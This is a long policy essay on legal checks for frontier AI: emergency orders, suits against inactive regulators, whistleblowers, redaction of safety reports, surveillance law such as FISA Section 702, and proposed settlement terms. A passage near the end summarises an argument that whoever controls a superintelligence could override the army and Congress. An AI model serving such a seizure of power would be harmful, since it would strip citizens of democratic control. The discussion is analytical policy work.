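Delay is easier to manage. If an order takes effect at once, a slow court costs the developer money but does not leave a dangerous model running. The greater risk to the public is that a judge wrongly lifts a justified order and the developer publishes the model's weights before the government can appeal. The judge could reduce that risk by keeping the order in force for a few days to allow an appeal. She could also lift the order in stages, since section 8 allows restrictions on particular users and purposes. For example, hospitals could start using the model again while the ban on publishing its weights continued.

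The government should also need stronger evidence the longer an order lasts. Adequate evidence could justify the first 45 days. After that, the law could require the Secretary to persuade a judge that the model more likely than not has the dangerous ability. By the second renewal, when his staff would have had more than seven months to test the model, it could require clear and convincing evidence. He would have to prove that the model has the ability, not that a disaster is likely, because even a 1 per cent chance of mass death can justify an order. A developer might obstruct the tests to benefit from the rising standard, so any time during which it refused access should not count.

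## What can the public do when a regulator fails to act?

People exposed to a dangerous model usually cannot contest a regulator's failure to issue an emergency order, although a developer that receives an order can contest it. Suppose an independent verification organisation (IVO) warned the Secretary of Commerce that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and three months later he had done nothing. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, he would not have to answer the IVO, give reasons or tell Congress that he had decided not to act.

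A nurse who worried about the same model could report it herself. But under the US House of Representatives bill, the Under Secretary must review incident reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public. If nobody read the nurse's report, she would have no remedy.

### Why American courts rarely order a regulator to act

To sue, the nurse would need standing, the legal right to bring a particular case. She must show that her injury is concrete and has happened or is imminent, that the defendant caused it, and that a court order would probably remedy it. She can have standing even if millions of others share the injury. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue over campaign-finance information that the law entitled every voter to see.

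The main difficulty for a member of the public who sues a regulator for failing to act is that the disaster she fears may never happen. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists feared that the government was intercepting their calls to foreign contacts. The US Supreme Court held that they could not sue, because they had not shown that interception was "certainly impending". The Court is also reluctant to accept an injury as grounds for suing if it depends on a stranger's choices. This makes it harder to sue over an AI model that is dangerous mainly because a stranger could misuse it.

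Courts sometimes accept a small risk of harm as grounds to sue. In 2006 an environmental group challenged a federal rule that allowed continued use of methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The rule exposed each American to about a 1 in 200,000 lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer. The group had nearly 500,000 members, so the D.C. Circuit inferred that two to four of them would develop skin cancer and let the group sue.

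A model with a 1 per cent chance of killing one American in 2,000 would also expose each person to a 1 in 200,000 risk. But there would be a 99 per cent chance that none of the group's members would die and a 1 per cent chance that about 250 would. A judge could call that injury speculative, even though death is worse than a treatable cancer. The law of standing is better suited to pollution that predictably harms a few people than to an unlikely catastrophe.

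A plaintiff with standing may still lose because of *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from carrying out lethal injections with drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. The Court reasoned that an agency must choose where to use its staff and money, and that an agency that does nothing is generally not coercing anyone. The second reason explains why a developer under an order gets a hearing and the nurse does not, but it is less persuasive when inaction could lead to thousands of deaths.

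The presumption does not hold when Congress requires the agency to act. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Court held that judges can compel an agency to take a specific action that the law requires. A plaintiff with standing could therefore sue if the Under Secretary missed the FRONTIER Act's deadlines for writing rules. But the Secretary "may" issue an emergency order and is not required to, so a judge could not compel one.

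*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is a partial exception. In 1999 campaigners petitioned the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and four years later it refused. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that Massachusetts could challenge the refusal, partly because rising seas were taking its coast and because states deserve "special solicitude" when they sue. The Court treated refusing to write a rule differently from refusing to enforce one, because the EPA had to explain publicly why it would not write a rule. It ordered the agency to base its reasons on the statute, but did not order it to regulate. The first greenhouse gas limits for cars came in 2010, more than ten years after the petition.

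A state might therefore challenge a regulator's refusal to write a rule on how IVOs should weigh risks, but it would have much more trouble challenging a failure to stop a particular model. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Supreme Court held that two states lacked standing to demand that the federal government arrest more immigrants.

### Citizen suits and state attorneys general

Congress can make such cases easier by creating citizen suits. The Clean Air Act lets private plaintiffs sue a polluter for breaking the law, or the EPA for failing to carry out a mandatory duty. Plaintiffs must usually give 60 days' notice, and they cannot sue a polluter that the government is already pursuing in court. A judge can order the polluter to comply and pay penalties to the Treasury. Plaintiffs still need standing, because Congress cannot waive that constitutional requirement.

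The FRONTIER Act does not provide for citizen suits. It relies instead on the US attorney general and state attorneys general, who could seek an injunction and up to $1 million for each day of a violation. State attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and IVO assessments. The bill also appears to let them receive an IVO's warning of imminent danger, so they might be the only officials outside the federal executive to learn that the Secretary had ignored one.

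They could not make him act on it, and they could not use section 5 to fine a developer for inadequate safeguards. They might try a general state law, such as public nuisance law, because the bill preserves laws that do not single out AI developers.

The US attorney general could also block state cases by suing a developer herself. No state could then start a case over the same violations, and any state case already under way would have to stop. It could resume only if the federal case ended without a binding resolution. An attorney general friendly to the developer could therefore sue, settle for a small penalty and leave the states unable to pursue the same violations. Congress could prevent this by letting states object to the settlement before a judge approved it.

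State attorneys general can enforce their own states' AI laws too, but the federal government has tried to limit those laws. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge them. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before any court had ruled on challenges to it by the department and Elon Musk's company xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The privacy group EPIC said the new law removed many important safety and testing requirements.

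Most state attorneys general are elected, so they have a reason to choose cases that win votes. Lau and colleagues report that in November Democrats won this office in five states where they had not held it, including Texas and Ohio. These wins may lead to more AI cases against both developers and the administration.

### Complaints and expert alerts in Europe

Article 85 of the EU's AI Act lets anyone complain to a national authority if they have grounds to think someone has broken the Act. The authority must take the complaint into account but does not have to open an investigation. For general-purpose models, only "downstream providers", the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, have a formal right under Article 89 to complain to the AI Office. A hospital's patients would not have this right, even if the company that built the hospital's software on such a model did.

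Article 90 gives a stronger role to the scientific panel of independent experts that advises the AI Office. The panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The alert must state the facts and the panel's reasons. The European Commission may then demand information, evaluate the model or restrict it, but it can also do nothing. If it had to publish its reasons for rejecting an alert, it could not hide its inaction as easily.

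People who want the EU's courts to intervene face much the same obstacle as in America. An individual can usually challenge an EU measure addressed to someone else only if it concerns them directly and individually. In 2021 the Court of Justice dismissed a case by families from several countries who wanted deeper cuts in emissions. It held that although climate change affected each family differently, this did not single any of them out. On that reasoning, a danger becomes harder to sue over as it threatens more people.

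The European Court of Human Rights has been more open to associations. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), it ruled for an association of older women and found that Switzerland had done too little about climate change, although it rejected the claims of four individual members. An association could bring a similar case against a European government over AI, but its evidence would be far weaker, because scientists can measure warming and nobody has observed an AI catastrophe.

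### Ombudsmen and legislative committees

An ombudsman investigates complaints that officials have acted badly or failed to act, but can usually only recommend a remedy. The European Ombudsman could ask the AI Office why it had ignored an alert. The United States has no general federal ombudsman.

In 2008 Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman, Ann Abraham, reported that regulators had failed for years to supervise Equitable Life, an insurer that nearly collapsed in 2000. The government rejected many of her findings, but its successor set aside about £1.5 billion for policyholders in 2010. Her investigation helped people who had lost savings. A similar report after an AI disaster would come too late for anyone killed, though it might make the next regulator more careful.

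Legislative committees can compel testimony. In 1924 the US Senate investigated why Attorney General Harry Daugherty had not prosecuted people suspected of corruption. Daugherty's brother, a banker, ignored a subpoena, and in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) the Supreme Court upheld the Senate's power to make him testify. A committee could make a Secretary of Commerce explain why he had left an AI model running. But it could not order him to stop the model, and the president could veto a bill that did.

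The majority party decides whom most congressional committees subpoena, so this check works best when the president's opponents control a chamber, as they will from January. Even then, a committee has to know about a problem before it can ask about it.

### Protection for whistleblowers

An engineer may know about a danger long before any committee does, but speaking up can be expensive. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to promise never to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They point out that most American laws protect private employees only when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing, while many of the most serious AI risks involve conduct that is still legal.

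Congress had not closed this gap by late November 2026. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees, and contractors, from retaliation for reporting security flaws, breaches of federal law or a company's failure to deal with a "substantial and specific" danger to the public. Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Broadband Breakfast reports that no committee has amended or voted on the House version. In June Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

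The FRONTIER Act, a July bill, grew out of a June discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), but left out the draft's whistleblower protections. A developer could therefore have to report an incident to the government, but the bill would not protect an engineer who revealed that the developer had never reported it.

California's SB 53 protects staff who work on serious safety risks. But if the danger they report breaks no law, it must threaten to kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, much the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act. An OpenAI employee who had foreseen the break-in at Hugging Face might not have met that test. Under Grassley's bill, she would have needed only a reasonable belief that the danger was substantial and specific, a standard that has long protected federal employees.

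A Utah bill from Republican Doug Fiefia would have let whistleblowers sue. It failed after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia plans to reintroduce it next session (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

Since August, the EU's whistleblower directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. An employee who has reported a breach to the authorities can go public if they take no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. She can go public at once if she reasonably believes the danger to the public is imminent. But the directive only protects reports about breaches of EU law, so it is less useful than Grassley's test when a danger breaks no law. Grassley's bill covers reports to managers, regulators and Congress, but not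 to journalists. A law that combined Grassley's definition of danger with the EU's rule on going public would protect more of the people who need it.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the Enron accounting scandal, offers a way to handle such disputes. An employee must show that her report contributed to her dismissal, and the company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

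### How much should the public see?

The Freedom of Information Act already lets officials withhold trade secrets and classified information, so the FRONTIER Act's exemption for IVO reports would matter most for the rest of a report. Normally, officials must release any part they can safely separate from the secrets, and a judge can read the document to check what they withheld. Under the bill, the public would lose both rights for these reports and would have to rely on the developer's redacted copy.

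The developer would have to publish the IVO's regular reports and describe and justify each redaction, but nobody would have to publish a supplementary report in which an IVO reversed an earlier finding. The public could spend months reading a favourable assessment that the IVO had already withdrawn.

There are good security reasons for withholding parts of these reports. An IVO may describe how its testers got past a model's safeguards, or which step in making a pathogen the model helps with. Nobody can take back such details once they are published, and a reader may be able to combine several harmless-looking ones into something dangerous. Secrecy can also encourage candour. American pilots report mistakes to a confidential scheme run by NASA, partly because doing so can spare them a penalty. The argument from candour is weaker for IVOs, because developers would have to give them access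 anyway.

But officials who ignored a warning would also have a selfish reason to keep it secret. If a state attorney general challenged a redaction, the Under Secretary would decide the dispute, even if the redacted passage showed that she had failed to act.

A panel of outsiders with security clearance could decide instead, by reading the whole report and publishing its opinion on whether each redaction was necessary. Since 1996 a panel of officials from several American agencies has heard appeals against decisions to keep documents classified. In most cases it has released at least part of what an agency had withheld. This shows that a second reader can find material that is safe to release. It doesn't prove that agencies usually withhold too much, because people probably appeal in the more promising cases.

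Delaying publication works for dangers that a developer can fix. Software researchers often give a company 90 days to repair a flaw before they publish the details, and an AI law could set a similar schedule for publishing descriptions of broken safeguards. Instructions for making a pathogen would be as dangerous after 90 days as before, so they would have to stay secret. The bill lets a developer postpone its own report on a model that it deploys confidentially for security reasons, but sets no final date for publication.

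Published summaries could expose an inactive regulator without revealing anything technical. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stages mock attacks on nuclear plants and publishes an annual count of the exercises and their results, without identifying the plants' weaknesses. The Secretary of Commerce could similarly publish how many warnings IVOs sent him, how many he answered and how long he took. The bill's annual report to Congress, due from January 2028, would summarise safety incidents but need not include these figures. Adding them would take little work and give committees and journalists a reason to ask questions.

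### Would more rights to sue stall regulation?

If anyone could sue a regulator for failing to act, an interest group could overwhelm it with lawsuits, and a developer could pay such a group to demand action against its rivals. Wildlife protection offers some support for this worry. In November 2000 the US Fish and Wildlife Service said it would have to stop most work on listing new endangered species for a year, because complying with court orders about habitat would use up its budget.

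The EPA's experience is more reassuring. Congress's auditor, the GAO, counted about 2,500 environmental cases against the agency between 1995 and 2010, with no clear upward trend. Trade associations and companies brought nearly half of them, while environmental and citizens' groups brought about 30 per cent. Denying the public the right to sue would not have kept the EPA out of court, because the businesses it regulates were suing it too.

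In 2014 the US Government Accountability Office examined lawsuits over missed deadlines. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had issued 32 major rules in five years, nine of them after settling such suits. The settlements set dates for the EPA's decisions but not their content. The suits sped up regulation but also let plaintiffs influence which work the agency did first.

Letting judges decide the merits of a case carries more risk. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, people can ask the EPA to regulate a chemical and, if it refuses, have a judge decide the question afresh. Campaigners petitioned against fluoride in drinking water in 2016. In September 2024, after two trials, a federal judge found that the fluoride posed an unreasonable risk and ordered the EPA to respond. A similar case about an AI model could last longer than the model stays in use, and a judge would have to settle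 a technical question on which experts disagreed.

Congress could require the Secretary to answer every IVO warning within a week and publish at least a summary of his reasons, and it could let people sue if he did not. A judge could then order him to decide but could not dictate the decision. Such a law might also help with standing. The voters in *Akins* could sue because a statute entitled them to information, so the nurse might be able to sue for the missing reasons without proving that the model would hurt her. But since a 2021 ruling, the Supreme Court has expected plaintiffs to show that missing information had real consequences for them. She could argue that she needed the reasons to decide whether to keep using the model with her patients.

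## Which freedoms could AI controls restrict, and how can law protect them?

Controls on AI can reduce people's privacy. The nurse who wants to know why the Secretary ignored a warning about a model might also object if his investigators read what she had typed into it. Controls can also limit what researchers publish, and they can leave the most capable models with the government and a few licensed companies, making both harder for anyone else to resist.

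### Identity checks and monitored conversations

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule. A cloud company cannot tell who is foreign without asking everyone, so an American student renting one chip for an afternoon might have had to prove her identity. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required checks only on customers renting enough computing power to train one of the largest models.

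California's version would have affected few people. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need almost 8,000 years to reach the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At $2 an hour per chip, a training run of that size costs about $140 million, and hardly anyone spends that much on cloud computing anonymously.

Monitoring conversations affects far more people, and developers already do some of it. In August 2025 OpenAI said that its staff review conversations in which a user seems to be planning to hurt someone, and that it may report imminent threats of serious harm to the police. A government worried about pathogens could require similar monitoring on every large chatbot.

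Because dangerous users are rare, even an accurate filter can flag far more innocent people than plotters. Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 1,000 of them are trying to make a weapon. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the plotters and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 950 plotters and about 500,000 innocent people. A second check could clear most of the innocent people, but only by examining their messages more closely.

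People also seek stored conversations for other purposes. In May 2025 a judge in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep conversations that users had deleted, though most of those users had nothing to do with the case. The duty lasted until September.

### Bostrom's argument for surveillance

Nick Bostrom has made the best-known case for watching everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that cannot be put back. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and humanity has not yet drawn one. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built a nuclear weapon from simple materials. If one person in a million wanted to use such a weapon, there would be about 8,000 such people today, and punishing them after an attack would not save the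 victims.

Bostrom argues that a vulnerable world would probably be devastated unless it left the "semi-anarchic default condition", in which states cannot reliably prevent crimes, no authority can make states cooperate, and some people will always want to cause destruction. One way out is policing so thorough that it stops nearly every attempt at destruction. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones, while software checks the recordings for signs of weapons-making. He does not recommend building this system now, and he accepts that it could help a tyrant, but he argues that people in a vulnerable world would have to weigh the risk of tyranny against the risk of devastation.

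Bostrom's argument depends on the weapon being cheap and easy to make. A frontier model is neither, because its developer needs thousands of advanced chips in large data centres. A government can monitor those buildings without monitoring the public. But if someone published the weights of a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, officials would have to monitor anyone with a suitable computer, or at least every company that sells synthetic DNA. A civil libertarian who accepts Bostrom's reasoning therefore has a reason to support strict rules for a few developers now, because those rules might prevent far more intrusive ones for everyone later.

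### Publishing code, methods and model weights

In the 1990s US export law treated encryption software as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, needed a licence to publish a program he had written, and he sued. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled in *Bernstein v. United States* that his source code was a form of expression and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint, a ban on speech before publication. Officials could refuse a licence without clear standards or prompt review by a judge. The full court then agreed to rehear the case, which erased the panel's ruling, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The best-known precedent for a right to publish code is therefore not binding, although other appeals courts have since agreed that code can be speech.

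In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), by contrast, a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had pieced it together from unclassified sources, but the judge reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could help another country build the bomb. About six months later a Madison newspaper printed a letter containing much the same information, and the government dropped the case.

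A paper describing a new way to train models is closer to Bernstein's program than to the bomb article, because most of its uses are harmless. A paper explaining how to make a model design pathogens is closer to the bomb article, and a judge might well block it. As with the bomb, though, the ban would help only until somebody else worked out the method.

Weights are harder to classify because people run them rather than read them. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld a ban on posting it, because Congress was targeting what the program did, not any idea it expressed. On that reasoning, a court could uphold a ban on publishing the weights of a model that tests had shown to be dangerous. It would be more likely to reject a ban that covered every model above a computing threshold, because many of those models would be harmless.

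The US government has so far avoided the question. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most capable closed models, but exempted published weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

Disclosure laws can also restrict free speech by forcing companies to speak. American courts generally let governments require businesses to disclose plain facts about their products, but are stricter when a law makes a business state an opinion. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In December 2025 xAI raised a free-speech claim against another California law, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend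 that law while the case continued. A law requiring a company to publish test results should therefore be easier to defend than one requiring it to say whether it thinks its model endangers humanity.

### The state's own AI

Limits on developers do not protect people from a government's own use of AI. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes a West Virginia woman with severe developmental disabilities whose Medicaid funds fell from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor began using a proprietary algorithm. A court ruled for her because the contractor had disclosed nothing about the algorithm's factors and had given no reasons specific to her. Katyal builds on the legal scholar John Hart Ely, who argued that judges should most closely scrutinize decisions where the political process neglects a minority. An algorithm trained on unrepresentative data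 can also fail to account for minorities, who may never find out.

AI also removes a practical limit on surveillance, the need for people to read what the government collects. Suppose an agency targets 350,000 people who each exchange 50 messages a day. Reading all 17.5 million messages would take 17,500 analysts, each reading 1,000 a day, whereas a language model could summarise them overnight. The privacy group EPIC (2026) warns that the US government wants to use AI on sensitive information about potentially millions of Americans, obtained without a warrant from data brokers and foreign-intelligence surveillance. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans, but that limit was set by a contract, and a less scrupulous supplier need not include it in its own.

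*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* argues that whoever controls a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, could defeat the army and ignore Congress, so democracy would continue only if the controller chose to allow it. Pettit would call that domination even if the controller were kind. Commenters on the essay replied that several such systems might restrain one another, and that Robert Oppenheimer did not seize power when he had the atomic bomb. The bomb is a weak comparison because a dictator who has one still needs soldiers, police and clerks who can refuse to obey, whereas a sufficiently capable AI could replace them. The point about rival systems is more persuasive, but spreading powerful models widely also gives more people the chance to misuse them.

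### Can strict controls stay narrow?

A civil libertarian can accept that some models are dangerous and still oppose strict controls. People use computers for almost everything, so a government that wants to prevent all dangerous AI must know who owns chips, what they run and what they publish. Officials might start by monitoring a few data centres, but as the technology gets cheaper they would have to monitor offices and then homes. They would also keep the best models for themselves.

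A threshold of 10²⁶ operations leaves ordinary users out, as defenders of controls point out, but a fixed threshold can come to cover more people over time. In the early 1970s the US Treasury required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. It did not change the figure for the next fifty years, while prices rose about sevenfold, so a rule for large sums came to cover the sale of a used car.

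AI could face more pressure of this kind. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that continued for five years, matching a model that now takes 10²⁶ operations would take less than 1 per cent as many and cost under $1 million instead of $140 million. The FRONTIER Act would not let the Under Secretary lower its threshold, so officials would have to ask Congress to extend the law to small companies and hobbyists.

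Another reply is that inspectors can verify compliance without seeing much private data. A meter on a chip could report how long it ran without recording what it calculated, and inspectors could take away only the results of their tests, as under managed access. Cryptographers can also prove some facts about a file without revealing it, though this is still impractical for an entire frontier training run. These methods suit checks on large training runs, where officials mainly need to know how much computing took place, but they offer chatbot users much less privacy because the evidence of misuse is in their messages. The civil-liberties objection is therefore much stronger against monitoring conversations or banning publications than against inspecting a few very large data centres.

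### What the 1978 surveillance law achieved

A civil-liberties settlement is a bargain, written into law, that gives the state a new power and sets enforceable limits on its use. The main American example is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. Congress passed it after a Senate committee revealed that intelligence agencies had spied on civil-rights leaders and opponents of the Vietnam War. FISA still let the government wiretap suspected spies inside the country, but only after showing a judge on a new secret court that there was probable cause to believe the target was a foreign power or its agent.

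From 1979 to 2012 the court approved nearly 34,000 applications and rejected 11, so critics called it a rubber stamp. Recent figures are less one-sided. Of the 257 applications it received in 2025, the court granted 157, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full, according to the Justice Department. But most of the changes came before the government filed its final version. The court modified only eight final applications for electronic surveillance.

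A judge's approval is only as reliable as the information it is based on. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Locke Step argues in *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a personal blog, that the case supports requiring warrants, because investigators could count the errors only by checking sworn applications line by line. That is a good argument for written applications, although the errors were found too late to protect Page.

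The settlement also depended on presidents obeying it. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised wiretaps without the court's orders, and the public did not find out until 2005. In 2008 Congress gave much of this surveillance a legal basis by adding Section 702 to FISA.

### Section 702 and searches for Americans

Under Section 702, the government does not need a separate court order for each target. Once a year, officials submit their rules for choosing targets and searching the data, and a court decides whether those rules are lawful, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees US intelligence, lists about 600 people and groups as targets of individual orders in 2025, and 349,823 targets under Section 702.

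The targets must be foreigners abroad, but the messages they exchange with Americans enter the same database. The FBI can then search it for a particular American without a warrant. Locke Step reports that the court counted more than 278,000 improper searches in an April 2022 opinion. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, says the people the FBI searched for included protesters, journalists, members of Congress and 19,000 campaign donors.

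Defenders of these searches say a warrant is unnecessary because the government already holds the messages lawfully. *Section 702*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares the searches to an investigator looking up a suspect's tax return. But unlike a taxpayer filing a return, someone emailing a cousin abroad does not knowingly send the message to the government. In February 2025 a federal district court became the first to find that such searches needed a warrant. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service reported that the case was on appeal.

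The FBI's searches of Section 702 data for information about Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023 and 5,518 in 2024, according to *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. The FBI had begun tightening its rules before Congress wrote many of them into law in April 2024. Staff must now choose to include Section 702 data in a search, justify the search in writing and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer. The Justice Department must audit every search for an American within 180 days.

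In 2025 the number rose again, to 7,413, perhaps partly for an innocent reason. ODNI's figures show that searches for evidence that prosecutors may have to disclose in court cases rose from 113 to 1,081, which could account for about half of the increase.

The official figures may also miss some searches. On 17 March 2026 the court objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' messages without the required approval and records, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The court still approved another year of surveillance. Homeland Security Newswire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* argues that the audits and the annual count missed the filtered results because nobody logged them as searches. The law required the government to publish the ruling or a summary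 by 13 September, but by late October it had published neither.

The dispute over filters matters for AI because a model could summarise everything an agency holds about someone without an analyst typing that person's name. If a law limited "searches", officials could say that none took place. The law should apply whenever a person or a program singles out someone's messages.

The 2024 law also expanded surveillance. It added drug trafficking to the purposes of collection and let the government compel help from almost any service provider with access to communications equipment, which could include the owner of a data centre. In January 2026 Goitein (2026) told Congress that this second change had vastly widened Section 702's potential reach.

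### A lapsed law and a weakened watchdog

Congress has always given Section 702 an expiry date, and the law lapsed on 12 June 2026. The House had rejected a short extension the day before by 218 votes to 198, partly because Democrats objected to the acting intelligence director. Collection has continued because the 2008 law keeps existing court orders in force until they run out. The current approval lasts until 17 March 2027. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* reports that Jay Clayton, now director of national intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection.

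Supporters want to renew the law before the new Congress meets in January. According to Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026), they hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, whereas the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the law. More than 25 civil-society groups oppose the plan because it would avoid a separate vote on requiring warrants. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), published on 4 December, says negotiators had not settled the matter as of 18 November.

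The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, would normally advise Congress in such a debate. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members, leaving one member when the board needs three to open new investigations. A federal judge ruled two of the dismissals unlawful, but an appeals court put those members' reinstatement on hold, and *Slaughter* has since made such claims harder to win. In April, *Congress Still Has a Chance To Curb Section 702 Surveillance Abuses* (Tuccille, 2026) quoted the board's report from 2023. The board's powers remained in law, but dismissing three members was enough to stop it from using most of them.

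### Britain's double lock

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 requires two people to approve the most intrusive surveillance, an arrangement known as the double lock. A minister must decide that a warrant is necessary and proportionate, and a judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must then approve it. The commissioner reviews the minister's decision much as a court would and does not make a fresh one. In an urgent case the warrant can take effect at once, but it lapses unless a commissioner approves it within three working days.

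Under the double lock, the minister answers to Parliament for her warrants, and the judge who reviews them is independent because she cannot dismiss him for rejecting one. Anyone who suspects unlawful surveillance can also complain to a special tribunal without first proving that it happened. In American courts, many such claims would fail for lack of standing because the claimants could not prove they had been watched.

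Commissioners approve nearly all the warrants they see. As with the American court, that could mean officials prepare careful applications or judges defer too readily. The record of MI5, the domestic intelligence service, is a better test. In 2023 the tribunal ruled that MI5 had unlawfully held people's data for years in systems without the required safeguards, and that the Home Office had failed to make adequate enquiries. The judges approving MI5's warrants learned of the problem only in 2019. Requiring approval from both a minister and a judge gave little protection while neither had these facts.

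In 2024 Parliament loosened some of the limits, making it easier for intelligence agencies to keep large datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. The agencies had argued that the old rules made it harder to train AI systems.

### A British call for broader protection

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights sees too little regulation as a threat to freedom. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* describes the committee's inquiry into what rules might protect people's rights as organisations develop and use AI. Witnesses told the committee that the government's "deregulatory" approach would not deal with harms that AI can spread quickly, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's 'deregulatory' AI approach won't protect human rights*. Another witness expected the government's promised bill to cover only future frontier models and therefore do little about systems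 already in use.

In September 2026 the committee called for a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator to address severe risks to human rights. A single regulator would give someone like the West Virginia woman one place to complain, whether a hospital, an employer or the police had used the system. It would also put more information and power in one office. Parliament could reduce that danger by keeping the regulator's inspection files away from the police and letting a tribunal hear complaints against the regulator.

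### Terms for an AI settlement

The table proposes terms for an AI law that would avoid some of the failures in both countries.

| Power | Limit | Who enforces it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on buyers of computing power | Only customers renting enough to train a model above the legal threshold; officials need a specific reason to see the records | A privacy regulator, by auditing cloud companies and officials | The cloud company deletes the records after three years unless a case is open |
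| Reading users' conversations | Only those linked to a named incident, with a warrant; no use in unrelated prosecutions, except to prevent an imminent threat to life | The judge who issues the warrant, and trial judges, who exclude misused evidence | The agency notifies users within 90 days unless a judge allows a delay, and deletes the conversations when the case closes |
| Copying model weights | Only for safety tests that cannot run on the developer's machines; no sharing with rivals or intelligence agencies | A court, which can award compensation for leaks | The agency deletes its copy after the test, and an outside auditor confirms it |
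| Blocking publication of weights or methods | Only material that would seriously help someone commit mass killing and is not already public | A judge, who hears the publisher within days | The block lapses after 30 days unless the government proves its case |
| Emergency orders against a model | Only an imminent catastrophic risk | A court, which can award compensation if the Secretary lacked adequate evidence | The order lapses on a fixed date unless new findings justify renewal |
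| Government use of AI to search personal data | Only purposes listed in the law; a warrant before a person or program singles out a resident's messages | A tribunal open to anyone, and auditors who report to the legislature | Permission lapses each year, and the whole law after five years, unless the legislature renews it |

People cannot challenge surveillance they never hear about, so notice is important. In 2025, the US government gave notice in only six criminal proceedings that it intended to use certain FISA information, according to ODNI. A duty to disclose such plans does little for someone whose messages an official reads but never uses in court. An AI law should also require notice to people whom investigators cleared, though a judge could allow a delay while a suspect might still destroy evidence.

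Deleting a conversation that the agency has finished with could destroy evidence that a user did not make a threat or that the government misread a model's behaviour. The agency could give each user a month to ask for a sealed copy before it deletes the file. This would keep some private data for longer, but only at the request of the person it concerned.

The Secretary should have to compensate a developer for suspending its model only if he lacked adequate evidence at the time. If he had to pay whenever a suspended model turned out to be safe, a single order could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and he might hesitate to stop a dangerous model. The narrower test would protect developers from careless or vindictive orders without penalising him for a reasonable precaution.

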